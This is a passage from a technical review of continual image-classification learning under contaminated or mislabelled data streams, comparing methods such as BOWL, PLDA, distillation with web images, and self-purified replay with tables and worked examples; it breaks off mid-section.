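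The model first trained on birds and dogs from CIFAR-10. It then received the other eight classes two at a time, contaminated with noisy copies of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images for each of three types of noise) and about 10,000 clean photographs from ten ImageNet classes. If all the contamination went into the stream alongside the 50,000 original images, noisy copies made up about 71% of the total and ImageNet photographs about 5%. The test images were clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

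| Learner | What it trains on |
|---|---|
| BOWL | Selected images in memory, plus generated images |
| GDumb | A random memory, balanced across classes |
| Experience replay | All incoming images, plus a random memory |
| Softmax rejection | Images the classifier is confident about |

BOWL had the highest final accuracy. The paper gives the accuracies only as a graph, so the ranking is more useful than any estimate of the gap. GDumb's accuracy stagnated early in training, and experience replay did worse, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to its training on everything. Softmax rejection removed some of the foreign images but suffered from forgetting. BOWL also learned faster than GDumb when the stream contained only one of the two kinds of contamination.

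This is real evidence that sorting can help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rejection. BOWL also chooses its training images and generates old ones, and the other learners lack at least one of these advantages. The missing comparison is BOWL with and without its rejection step on the contaminated stream. The 2024 paper makes that comparison only on clean CIFAR-10:

| Version of BOWL | Accuracy after the second pair of classes (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Average change on earlier classes (points) |
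|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.80 | 62.70 | −15.11 |
| No rejection | 37.19 | 58.29 | −31.42 |
| No selection of informative images | 80.05 | 50.55 | −40.98 |
| No defence against forgetting | 65.15 | 19.52 | −68.97 |

Removing rejection lowered final accuracy by 4.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs, but it doubled forgetting. This stream had no contamination, so the filter could only have discarded ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The filter may have helped by slowing learning, since training on fewer unfamiliar images overwrites less of what the model already learned. Some of BOWL's lead on the contaminated stream could have the same cause.

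The contaminating data was also less foreign than it sounds. The noisy copies show the same ten classes as the clean images, so a learner that trained on them might have done better on noisy test images, which the experiment didn't include. In ImageNet's usual numbering, the ten foreign classes are seven kinds of fish plus cocks, hens and ostriches. About three in ten of these supposedly irrelevant photographs therefore showed birds, and "bird" was one of the model's first two classes. BOWL was supposed to reject ostriches and accept aeroplanes, although it had seen neither before, and only the design of the experiment made ostriches irrelevant and aeroplanes a new class to learn.

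On CIFAR-10, BOWL accepted or rejected images in batches of eight. If clean and contaminated images were shuffled together in the proportions above, only about one batch in 100,000 would be entirely clean. So either the filter accepted many mixed batches, or the images arrived in an order that made sorting easier.

Irrelevant images don't always do this much damage. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014) mixed random photographs from a collection with about 75,000 classes into CIFAR-10 and found that even a large number of them didn't significantly reduce an ordinary model's accuracy. That model trained on all the data together, but in a continual learner with a small memory, every useless image stored takes the place of an old example. If GDumb's memory contained the same mix of images as the stream, only about a quarter of it would have been clean.

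### Why continual learning needs detection

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, give a mathematical argument that a class-incremental learner needs good OOD detection. It starts from a factorisation. For an image $x$, the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ is

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k)\; P(\text{task } k \mid x).$$

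This follows from the ordinary rule for joint probabilities and the assumption that no image belongs to two classes or two tasks. The classifier may never compute the two factors separately, but they can always be derived from its output.

Suppose the camera model learned cars and trucks in task 1 and pedestrians and cyclists in task 2. The image shows a truck. Each task has a detector that estimates the probability that the image belongs to that task. The detectors give scores of 0.9 for task 1 and 0.3 for task 2. Dividing each score by their sum gives task probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

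| Class | Probability within its task | Probability of the task | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Truck | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| Cyclist | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.200 |

The model correctly answers "truck". If the detectors' outputs were swapped, "truck" would fall to 0.225 and "cyclist" would rise to 0.60. The model would be wrong even though it could still tell trucks from cars.

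Kim and colleagues measure errors by cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right answer. The argument then has three main steps:

1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total loss is the loss within the task plus the loss on the task. In the example, $0.105 + 0.288 = 0.393$, which is $-\ln 0.675$. Reducing either part improves the whole prediction.
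2. Good detectors guarantee good task prediction. If detector $k$ has loss $\delta_k$ and the image belongs to task $t$, the loss on the task is at most $e^{\delta_t}\sum_k(1-e^{-\delta_k})$. The two detectors have losses of 0.105 and 0.357, so the limit is 0.444, and the actual loss is 0.288. Conversely, the task probabilities can themselves serve as detectors, and no detector's loss will then exceed the loss on the task.
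3. Losses can't be negative, so neither part can be larger than the total. Any model with a small total loss therefore has a small loss within the task and a small loss on the task, which by step 2 also implies good detectors.

Good class-incremental prediction thus requires both good detection and good within-task prediction, and the two together are sufficient. This explains why a learner that has forgotten nothing within each task can still confuse trucks with cyclists.

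So far, "out-of-distribution" has only meant "from another learned task". Kim and colleagues extend the result to images from outside all the tasks by adding a category, "none of these". Its weight is the product of each detector's probability that the image does *not* belong to its task. If two detectors give a deer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 of belonging to their tasks, the weight is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Dividing by the sum of all three weights, $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.72 = 1.02$, gives "none of these" a probability of 0.71.

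The theorem is about the predictions of a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't imply that the learner should keep detected images out of training. Pedestrians, for example, are out-of-distribution for the detector of task 1, but the model has to learn them in task 2. The theorem also doesn't show that existing detectors are good enough. Liu, one of its authors, writes in his slides that the theory describes what a system should achieve but not how to achieve it.

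### New images of old classes

Many continual learning methods assume that everything in a new batch belongs to a new task, but without labels, nobody knows whether that's true. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (He and Zhu, 2022) gives the example of a phone app that recognises food. Users will keep photographing dishes the app already recognises, and if it treated every photograph as a new dish, it would create duplicate classes.

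The learner therefore has to separate old classes from new ones before each update. He and Zhu tested this on CIFAR-100, split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Before each new task, the detector had to distinguish test images of all the classes learned so far from images of the classes in that task.

They describe two ways continual training can make this harder. Because the model has few or no old examples left, its outputs for both known and unknown images become biased towards the newest classes. Methods for reducing forgetting also tend to lower the model's confidence, which reduces the difference in confidence between known and unknown images.

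The method corrects the bias by dividing each class's output by the size of that class's weights in the final layer. It then raises an image's confidence score if the model clearly prefers one class within the predicted task. The method needs no change to training. Its AUROC was 0.73–0.75, depending on the number of tasks, compared with 0.68–0.69 for ordinary softmax confidence.

That is an improvement, but still poor for deciding what to learn. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, even the new method misclassified about 80% of the new-class images as known. If 50 out of 1,000 road frames showed deer, a detector with those error rates would flag about 48 ordinary frames and only 10 frames with deer. A learner that made a new class out of everything flagged would get a class made up mostly of ordinary road.

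### Asking a person after deployment

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, avoid that problem by asking a person to label each flagged image. Their system, PLDA, uses a pretrained image model that never changes. The model turns each image into a list of features $z$, and PLDA stores the average features $\mu_i$ of each class $i$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary around those averages. PLDA measures novelty by the Mahalanobis distance,

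$$D_i(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_i)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_i)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a class average, and counts a deviation as larger if the features rarely vary in that direction. The best version also subtracts the distance to the average of all the initial training data. PLDA flags an image if it is too far from every class the model has learned well, or if it is close to a class the model has only started to learn.

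If the person answers with one of the original classes, PLDA changes nothing. For a newer class with $n$ earlier examples, it updates the average:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{n\mu_i+z}{n+1}.$$

After 30 updates the class counts as well learned. Learning one class leaves the averages of all the others untouched, so nothing is overwritten.

In the experiments, half of each dataset's classes were available before deployment. The stream then contained 50 images of every class, old and new, in random order. Dataset labels were used in place of the person's answers. The F-score in the table combines precision (the share of flagged images that really were new) with recall (the share of new images that the system flagged).

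| Dataset | Detection F-score (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Accuracy with all the data at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |

The last column is for the same kind of classifier. PLDA averaged 87.9% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for the best of seven ordinary continual learners, even though Kaymak and colleagues gave those learners perfect detection.

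A mediocre detector was good enough for nearly the best possible accuracy because its mistakes did little harm and never put a wrong label into the model. A false alarm led to one unnecessary question, and a missed image lost one of about 50 chances to learn the class.

A real deployment would be harder. About half the images in the stream came from new classes, and if fewer did, a larger share of the queries would be false alarms. Kaymak and colleagues also chose the thresholds to make precision and recall similar, which requires some knowledge of the unknown data. Every new image also belonged to a class worth learning. PLDA has no ignore set, so if a broken sensor sent frames of static, it would keep querying them until static became a well-learned class. That might be acceptable, since a noise class worked well for Guo and colleagues.

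The main drawback is the time people spend answering questions. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 updates per class improved accuracy by only 0.36 points on average, so it seems sensible to stop at 30 and save about a quarter of the questions.

### When the detector changes too

Mistakes could build up in all these systems. Kim and colleagues warn that any error in OOD detection carries over into the learning that follows. If the detector is part of the model being updated, errors in learning can also make detection worse. In BOWL, for instance, contaminated images that get into the memory can shift the threshold so that it admits more of them. A filter that rejects unusual but good images would instead learn from a narrower range of images, and might then reject even more good ones.

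There is little direct evidence on how serious this is. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021) criticises earlier open-world studies for neglecting the effect of forgetting on detection. But in its experiments, as in He and Zhu's, the detector's decisions don't determine what the model trains on next, so errors can't feed back. He and Zhu's results suggest that updating alone doesn't steadily ruin a detector. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.68 with both 5 and 20 tasks, although the two cases aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ in size. In BOWL's contaminated stream, errors could feed back, and performance still improved during training, but there were only four updates after the initial training, which is too few to rule out a slow drift.

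The objection seems strongest for learners that turn their own unchecked detections into labels. It is much weaker for PLDA, where the features and the covariance matrix are frozen and a person checks every example before it changes an average. The person could be wrong, but the experiments assume perfect answers. A learner such as BOWL would probably benefit from setting its threshold using a small store of trusted examples that the stream can't alter.

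A frozen detector can't learn new features. Li and colleagues' network, which couldn't recognise dogs as new, would never improve if it were frozen. PLDA largely avoids this problem by starting with a very good pretrained model. With a smaller model, whose training had excluded classes similar to those in the tests, average accuracy fell from 87.9% to 66.7% and the detection F-score from 78.7% to 66.4%. The two models differ in several ways, so the drop isn't all due to the excluded classes. But a frozen detector still depends on the features it starts with, and those may not capture the unknowns that matter most.

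## Unrelated unlabelled images used to reduce forgetting

BOWL tries to discard irrelevant images, but some other continual learners deliberately collect them, because an image that is useless as an example of any class can still help reduce forgetting. Whether this works depends largely on what the learner has to output for those images.

Unrelated images had already caused problems in semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on six animal classes from CIFAR-10 and varied how many of the unlabelled images came from other classes. They found that images from other classes could make a model worse than one trained with no unlabelled images.

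### Copying the old model's answers to web images

Distillation compares the outputs of the old and new models on a set of images. A class-incremental learner has few suitable images, because the new task's images all show new classes and the replay memory is small. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adds images from two collections, one of 80 million images and one of 14 million, after removing the classes that appear in its tests.

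For an image $x$, the distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{dst}} = -\sum_{y} p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\ln p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x),$$

which is smallest when the new model gives every class the same probability as the old model did. A second loss, the confidence loss, teaches a model to be unsure. With $K$ classes it is

$$L_{\text{cnf}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\ln p(y\mid x),$$

which is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$.

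Suppose the camera model knows four classes and receives a photograph of a cathedral. A pseudo-label, a confidence loss and distillation would each train it towards a different output (the numbers are invented):

| Training signal | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Confidence loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pseudo-label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

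Distillation preserves the old model's uncertainty, whereas the pseudo-label treats a 40% guess as certain. If training on pedestrians has pushed the new model's output to 0.1 for car, 0.1 for truck, 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.2 for cyclist, the distillation loss is 1.98. The loss is lowest, at 1.28, when the new model's output matches the old model's, so training pulls the output back.

Although the old model's output for a cathedral is meaningless, copying it presumably limits how far the parameters can drift, because the model uses the same parameters for cathedrals as for trucks.

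For each new task, the learner goes through four steps:

1. It looks through up to a million web images and picks as many as it has labelled images. About 30% are the ones that the previous model most confidently assigns to an old class, in equal numbers per class. The other 70% are random.
2. It trains a separate teacher model on the new classes, with the confidence loss on the web images and the replay memory.
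3. It trains the main model on the labelled images, and also to match the previous model, the new teacher and a combination of the two.
4. It briefly retrains the final layer with equal weight for every class, because there are far more images of new classes than of old ones. It then deletes the web images.

The previous model's predicted class helps decide which images to keep, but is never used as a training label. The random images also help with this selection, because an overconfident model would select irrelevant images as examples of old classes. The main model learns from its teachers to have low confidence on irrelevant images.

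Many earlier methods applied distillation to one task's classes at a time. If cars and trucks were learned in one task and cyclists in another, this preserves the model's ability to tell a car from a truck, but not a truck from a cyclist. Lee and colleagues apply distillation to all the old classes at once.

They tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, learned five at a time from small versions of the images. E2E was the best earlier method. The scores are averages over every stage after the first:

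| Method | Web images | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | No | 47.7 | 17.9 |
| E2E | Yes | 49.2 | 17.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | No | 50.0 | 16.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | 55.2 | 9.6 |
| Training with all old data kept | No | 68.0 | 3.3 |

The method's main result is a relative accuracy gain over E2E of 15.8% with web images (7.5 points) and 4.8% without them (2.3 points). The larger gain slightly overstates the method's advantage, because E2E didn't have the web images in that comparison. When both have them, the lead is still large, at 6.0 points, and forgetting falls by almost half. The same images did little for E2E, which distils one task at a time, so extra data isn't enough without a suitable way to use it.

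### Which web images help

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the images, on CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task:

| Chosen to resemble old classes | Chosen as irrelevant | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65.0 | 12.1 |
| None | Random | 67.6 | 9.0 |
| Most confident | None | 66.0 | 7.8 |
| Most confident | Least confident | 65.7 | 10.2 |
| Most confident | Random | 68.1 | 7.7 |

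Random images alone gave most of the gain in accuracy. Images that resemble old classes reduced forgetting more than random images did but raised accuracy less, which suggests that the model retained old classes partly by learning new ones less well. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was highest when 80% of the web images were random and forgetting was lowest when 20% were, so the best mixture depends on the goal.

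The fourth row shows that picking the images most novel to the old model was much worse than picking at random. Lee and colleagues explain that such images all produce nearly the same flat output and probably cover only a small region of what is irrelevant. Training needs varied irrelevant images, and selecting those with the most extreme novelty scores doesn't provide that variety.

In another test, they grouped the web images by how far their classes were from the training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. Closer classes helped more, but even the most distant group was better than using no web images.

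The evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. Adding it to the teacher raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.0%, which is within the variation between runs. The loss might also lower accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues found this effect when they trained a model to be uncertain about outliers, but it couldn't be measured here because the test images were ordinary ones. Some test-time methods use a similar idea, maximising entropy on unknown images.

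### Flowers, empty scenes and Caltech-256

Since Lee and colleagues also kept 2,000 old images in a replay memory, their experiment doesn't show how much unrelated images can do without one. Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Prior-Free Continual Learning with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, gave the learner no old images at all. For distillation it had only the new task's images and Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 256 categories. These are the final accuracies on all classes:

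| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks (%) | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks (%) | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 8.62 | 7.92 |
| New task | 20.71 | 12.92 | 19.16 |
| Caltech-256 | 25.93 | 11.52 | 7.91 |
| Both | 60.88 | 28.88 | 14.84 |
| Both, with selection | 67.33 | 29.83 | 18.75 |

Adding the unrelated photographs tripled accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zhuo and colleagues tried using only half of each batch for distillation, choosing the images on which the old and new models disagreed most. This filter is unusual because it selects images by how much the model is changing on them rather than by how strange they are. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but produced no gain over using the new task's images alone.

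Some of the improvement may not come from distillation. Zhuo and colleagues mix unrelated images with new-task images in each batch, which also keeps the batch-normalisation statistics from reflecting only the newest task.

Caltech-256 is also less unrelated than it sounds. It includes aeroplanes, cars, frogs and horses, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. More convincing evidence comes from a comparison of four collections, each cut to 8,000 images, with selection turned on:

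| Unrelated images | Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Flowers | 31.35 |
| Scenes with no prominent object | 49.07 |
| Scenes with a prominent object | 67.54 |
| Caltech-256 | 66.35 |

Using flower images raised accuracy by 11 points over using the new task's images alone, even though CIFAR-10 has no flower class. Using the scenes without a prominent object raised it by 28. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the differences to how varied the images are. Flower images constrain the network only on a narrow range of inputs, so its behaviour on other inputs can still change. Similarly, distillation on blurred images seemed to give Pawlak and colleagues' learner little protection against forgetting on sharp ones. Overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes probably also explains part of the difference.

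Accuracy rose from 38% with 500 Caltech-256 images to 65% with 5,000, but only to 67% with all 30,607. None of these experiments used random pixels or frames from a broken sensor, so the results support keeping varied photographs but are not evidence for keeping static.

### A reference network that learns from everything

Both of those studies had plenty of labels for the new tasks. Ameli Kalkhoran, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2023), in *A Distinct Unsupervised Reference Model from the Environment Helps Continual Learning*, studied a learner with very few. Their main CIFAR-100 test had ten tasks of ten classes, with 25 labelled images per class. Each task also came with 9,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, which could show past, current or future classes, and 9,000 from another dataset. They call this setting open-set semi-supervised continual learning.

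Their system has two networks. The reference network trains on every unlabelled image, without filtering the images or assigning them to classes. It uses contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, for instance with different crops and colours, and different features to different images. Because this training uses no labels, an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a cathedral, can't be mislabelled.

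The learner network does the classification, and unlabelled images have to pass a filter before they reach it. For each known class, the system averages the reference network's features over the labelled examples to get a prototype. An image's score is its highest cosine similarity to any prototype. If $S$ is the set of scores for the labelled images, the thresholds in the published algorithm are

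$$\tau = \text{mean}(S) + \eta\,\text{var}(S),$$

with $\eta=-4$ for the looser one and $\eta=-2$ for the stricter one. Say the labelled images have a mean score of 0.80 and a variance of 0.02. The thresholds are then 0.72 and 0.76, with these results for three invented images:

| Image | Score | Use in the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.78 | Distillation, and extra training example |
| Bus | 0.74 | Distillation only |
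| Cathedral | 0.40 | None |

Distillation here means training the learner to match the reference network's similarity scores for pairs of images. An image above the stricter threshold also gets a pseudo-label, which the system uses cautiously, mainly to decide whether the image belongs to a past class. These images supplement the replay memory when the learner has to distinguish new classes from old ones.

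Ameli Kalkhoran and colleagues varied the mixture of related images (from CIFAR-100) and unrelated ones (from CIFAR-10):

| Related images per task | Unrelated images per task | Unrelated share (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 21.0 |
| 4,500 | 9,000 | 67 | 27.0 |
| 4,500 | 4,500 | 50 | 26.8 |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 50 | 30.4 |
| 9,000 | 4,500 | 33 | 30.0 |

Accuracy depends on the number of related images, and the share of unrelated ones has little effect of its own. Doubling the unrelated images changed accuracy by less than half a point, while doubling the related ones raised it by more than 3 points. Accuracy was 31.6% when photographs from two more datasets brought the unrelated share to 75%. With only unrelated images, it was 19.6%, still better than the 15.9% of Co²L, a similar learner that uses neither a reference network nor unlabelled images.

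The unrelated images did no visible harm and may have helped a little. But they were fairly mild contamination, because CIFAR-10 has the same image size and style as CIFAR-100, and its cats and trucks look much like CIFAR-100's leopards and pickup trucks.

The next test removed parts of the filter:

| Unlabelled images used for distillation | Extra examples from the stricter threshold | Final accuracy (%) |
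|---|---|---|
| All | No | 20.7 |
| Filtered | No | 24.5 |
| All | Yes | 29.2 |
| Filtered | Yes | 30.4 |

Using every image for distillation, with no filter, lowered the score by 1.2 points in the full system and by 3.8 points without the extra examples. The filter therefore helps distillation but isn't essential to it. The test did not include unfiltered images as extra examples with pseudo-labels, where a filter would presumably matter most.

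Keeping the networks separate also seems important. On CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images per class, Co²L reached 58.3% without unlabelled data. When it trained one network on both the labels and contrastive learning, with Tiny ImageNet as the unrelated source, accuracy fell to 42.2%. Contrastive pretraining on the first task's unlabelled images, followed by ordinary training, gave 61.3%, and the two-network system gave 72.8%. With only 50 labels per class, though, joint training improved on Co²L, so whether it hurts depends on how much the network can learn from the labels alone.

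This design also avoids much of the feedback problem that could affect BOWL. The filter's decisions don't affect what the reference network trains on, and the prototypes come only from labelled images, so a wrongly accepted cathedral image can't shift the filter. Detection improved over the ten tasks. However, training both networks took about 28 minutes per task, compared with 8.5 minutes for Lee and colleagues' method.

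### Old images in a new task

Pseudo-labels are harder to avoid when a task has no labels. In *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the learner only the names of the new classes and unlabelled images. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, estimates how well each image fits each name. CLIP's parameters stay frozen, and the learner fits a classifier on its features.

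One test contaminated every task after the first with images from earlier tasks. These images weren't marked as old, and the learner had to assign them to the new classes, so every label it gave them was wrong. In the camera example, trucks would turn up in the second task, and the learner would have to label each one a pedestrian or a cyclist.

PACIL, Tang and colleagues' method, trains on soft labels, meaning a probability for each new class. The earlier method N2L trains on hard labels, meaning the single most likely class. These are final accuracies averaged over six datasets, each split into tasks in two ways:

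| Method | No old images (%) | 20% old images (%) | 50% old images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIL, soft labels | 71.1 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| N2L, hard labels | 68.2 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Even at 50%, both methods scored well above CLIP without any training, which scored 53.9%. Some losses were larger than the average. On pictures of aircraft types, which are very difficult for CLIP, PACIL's final accuracy over ten tasks fell from 49.7% to 40.6%.

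When a label is wrong, a soft one pulls the classifier less far in the wrong direction than a hard one. If an image shows an old class and $q$ is the list of probabilities its label assigns to the new classes, the squared distance between $q$ and the true label is $1+\lVert q\rVert^2$. This distance is 2 for a hard label and 1.1 for probabilities spread evenly over ten classes.

The results support this only in part. At 50% contamination, PACIL's final accuracy fell by about as much as N2L's, and its accuracy averaged over all stages fell by more (3.4 points compared with 2.3). Tang and colleagues attribute this to a step that groups each task's images into one cluster per new class, because images from old classes fit none of the clusters and can shift them. They suggest adding a cluster for such images, and leave unknown classes to future work. The test therefore covers familiar images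 in the wrong task, and provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones such as deer or holiday photographs.

Pseudo-labels also do worse when the model making them is poor. Ameli Kalkhoran and colleagues tested DM, a 2021 method that trains on its own confident predictions. On CIFAR-100, with 50 labels per class and unrelated images from Tiny ImageNet, DM reached 38.5%, slightly ahead of their own system. With Tiny ImageNet as the main dataset, where every method was much less accurate, DM reached about 5%, while Co²L without unlabelled data reached 15%. The methods differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with DM training on its own wrong predictions.

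*Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) checks pseudo-labels before using them for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. It accepts a pseudo-label only if the model is confident and the features are close to the prototype of that class. The second check is sensible, but the unlabelled images come from the same distribution as the current labelled ones, so the paper doesn't test it on unrelated data. The check would probably fail in cases like Li and colleagues' dogs.

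The experiments suggest that the 2018 warning was right about treating irrelevant images as class examples, but that it does not justify deleting them. Contrastive learning and distillation can use these images with little risk, and the confidence loss probably can too. The dangerous use is training on pseudo-labels as if they were correct, because every image that belongs to none of the available classes gets a wrong label. Human annotators can make the same error when they have to choose from a fixed list.

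A filter could therefore decide how to use an image as well as whether to keep it. The holiday photographs in the camera's training folder could be used for distillation and then deleted. This would work poorly for the deer frames, because neither distillation nor the confidence loss gives the model a deer class. Distillation on a deer frame preserves the model's ability to recognise trucks, and the confidence loss trains it to make low-confidence predictions on deer. Deleting the frame afterwards would still remove an example the model needs to learn the deer class.

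## Wrong labels in the replay memory

Wrong labels, such as "car" for a truck or "cyclist" for a deer, matter more when the learner has a replay memory. If a wrongly labelled image enters the memory, the learner trains on it again in later tasks, and it takes the place of a correct example. A wrong label trains the model directly towards a wrong answer, whereas a few corrupted images with correct labels did little harm on CIFAR-10.

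### A memory of 500 with 200 wrong labels

Suppose 40% of the labels in a stream are wrong, and the learner fills a memory of 500 examples by random sampling. On average, the memory will hold 500 × 0.4 = 200 wrong labels. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{500 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 11$, so the number of wrong labels will nearly always be between 178 and 222.

If each task has 10,000 images and every update uses ten new images and ten stored ones, the learner makes 1,000 updates per task and draws 10,000 images from the memory, or 20 for each of the 500 places. A wrong label affects only one update if its image is never stored, but a stored one affects about 20 updates in every later task for as long as it stays in the memory. Random sampling gradually replaces old images, but 40% of the replacements have wrong labels too.

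A small memory also makes wrong labels easier to memorise. With ten classes, about 50 stored images have the label "truck". Around 30 of them show trucks, and the other 20 show a mix of the other nine classes. With a large dataset, the network could learn what most of the "truck" images have in common, but with only 50 it can memorise them all. Once the truck task is over, it has few other trucks to learn from.

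Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, tested how much this matters. They gave an ordinary replay learner five tasks of two classes each, made between 0% and 60% of the labels wrong at random, and plotted accuracy on the first task after each later one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the curves fell faster as the share of wrong labels rose. On CIFAR-10, any amount of label noise sped up forgetting sharply. These are the final accuracies over all ten classes, with a memory of 300 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10:

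| Training | MNIST, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no replay | 19.3 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 17.0 |
| In sequence, random memory | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| All tasks together | 94.5 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 46.7 | 30.0 |

A model that knows only the latest two of ten classes can score at most 20%, so replay had practically no effect on CIFAR-10. These scores reflect both forgetting and poor initial learning. GDumb trains only on its memory, so its scores show the effect of wrong labels in memory more directly. With 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, it scored 45.8% with clean labels (a figure from its original paper), 29.2% with 20% wrong labels and 22.0% with 40%.

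### How self-purified replay cleans the memory

Kim and colleagues' own method, self-purified replay (SPR), tries to keep wrong labels out of the memory while still learning from the images themselves. It works like this:

1. New images wait in a delayed buffer, which holds 500 on CIFAR-10.
2. When the buffer is full, a network called the expert trains on those images by contrastive learning, which ignores the labels.
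3. For each label, SPR builds a graph of the images that have it. The link between two images is the cosine similarity of their features, with negative values set to zero.
4. SPR scores how central each image is in its graph, and fits two overlapping distributions to the scores, one for probably correct labels and one for probably wrong ones. This gives each image a probability of being correct, which is also its chance of entering the purified memory.
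5. A second network, the base network, trains by contrastive learning on the images in both stores. To classify anything, SPR copies this network, adds a classifier, and trains the copy on the purified memory alone.

The centrality $c_v$ of image $v$ depends on the centrality of the images it resembles:

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_u a_{v,u}\,c_u$$

where $a_{v,u}$ is the similarity between images $v$ and $u$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Say five images have the label "truck". Three are ordinary trucks with a similarity of 0.8 to each other, one is a truck at night, and one is really a car. The night truck and the car have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. Solving the equations gives these scores (the similarities are invented):

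| Image labelled "truck" | Similarity to each ordinary truck | Centrality, relative to an ordinary truck |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Truck at night | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Car | 0.2 | 0.38 |

To make the scores more reliable, SPR repeats the calculation on several randomly thinned copies of the graph and averages the results.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the filter removed 70.5% of them. In a memory of 500, that would leave about 59 wrong labels instead of 200. Kim and colleagues also tested the filter and the contrastive training separately:

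| Method | MNIST, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memory | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Contrastive training only | 81.5 | 69.2 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 22.4 |
| Filter only | 80.1 | 79.0 | 77.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| SPR (both) | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 |

The filter matters most when there are many wrong labels. With 20% wrong, contrastive training alone was slightly better than the filter alone.

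When all the labels were correct, the filter lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SPR reached 44.3%, compared with 47.4% for the same method without the filter and 45.8% for GDumb. Kim and colleagues suspect that the filter leaves out parts of each class.

The filter did even worse on WebVision, a collection of web images with real labelling mistakes. Full SPR reached 40.0%, compared with 48.0% for contrastive training alone. Kim and colleagues blame abstract classes such as "spiral", whose images don't form one clear cluster. This result is a serious problem for the method, which is meant to handle real labelling mistakes.

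### Purity against diversity

Strict cleaning can hurt the model. The truck at night is labeled correctly, but it scores well below the ordinary trucks, so a strict enough filter would reject it together with the car. The easiest examples to trust are the most typical ones, and a model that replays only those may not learn what a truck looks like at night.

Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, treat this as a trade-off between purity, the share of stored images with correct labels, and diversity, how widely the images of each class are spread in feature space. Their method, PuriDivER, gives an image $x$ with label $y$ the score

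$$S(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y) + \frac{\alpha}{|M_y|}\sum_{x' \in M_y}\cos\big(f_y(x), f_y(x')\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the label, $M_y$ is the set of stored images with that label, and $f_y$ gives the features that matter most for class $y$. A high loss suggests a wrong label, because networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. A high average similarity means that the image adds little variety. Whenever a new image arrives, the learner adds it to the memory and deletes the image with the highest score.

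The weight $\alpha$ decides which goal matters more. With invented losses and similarities, the scores are:

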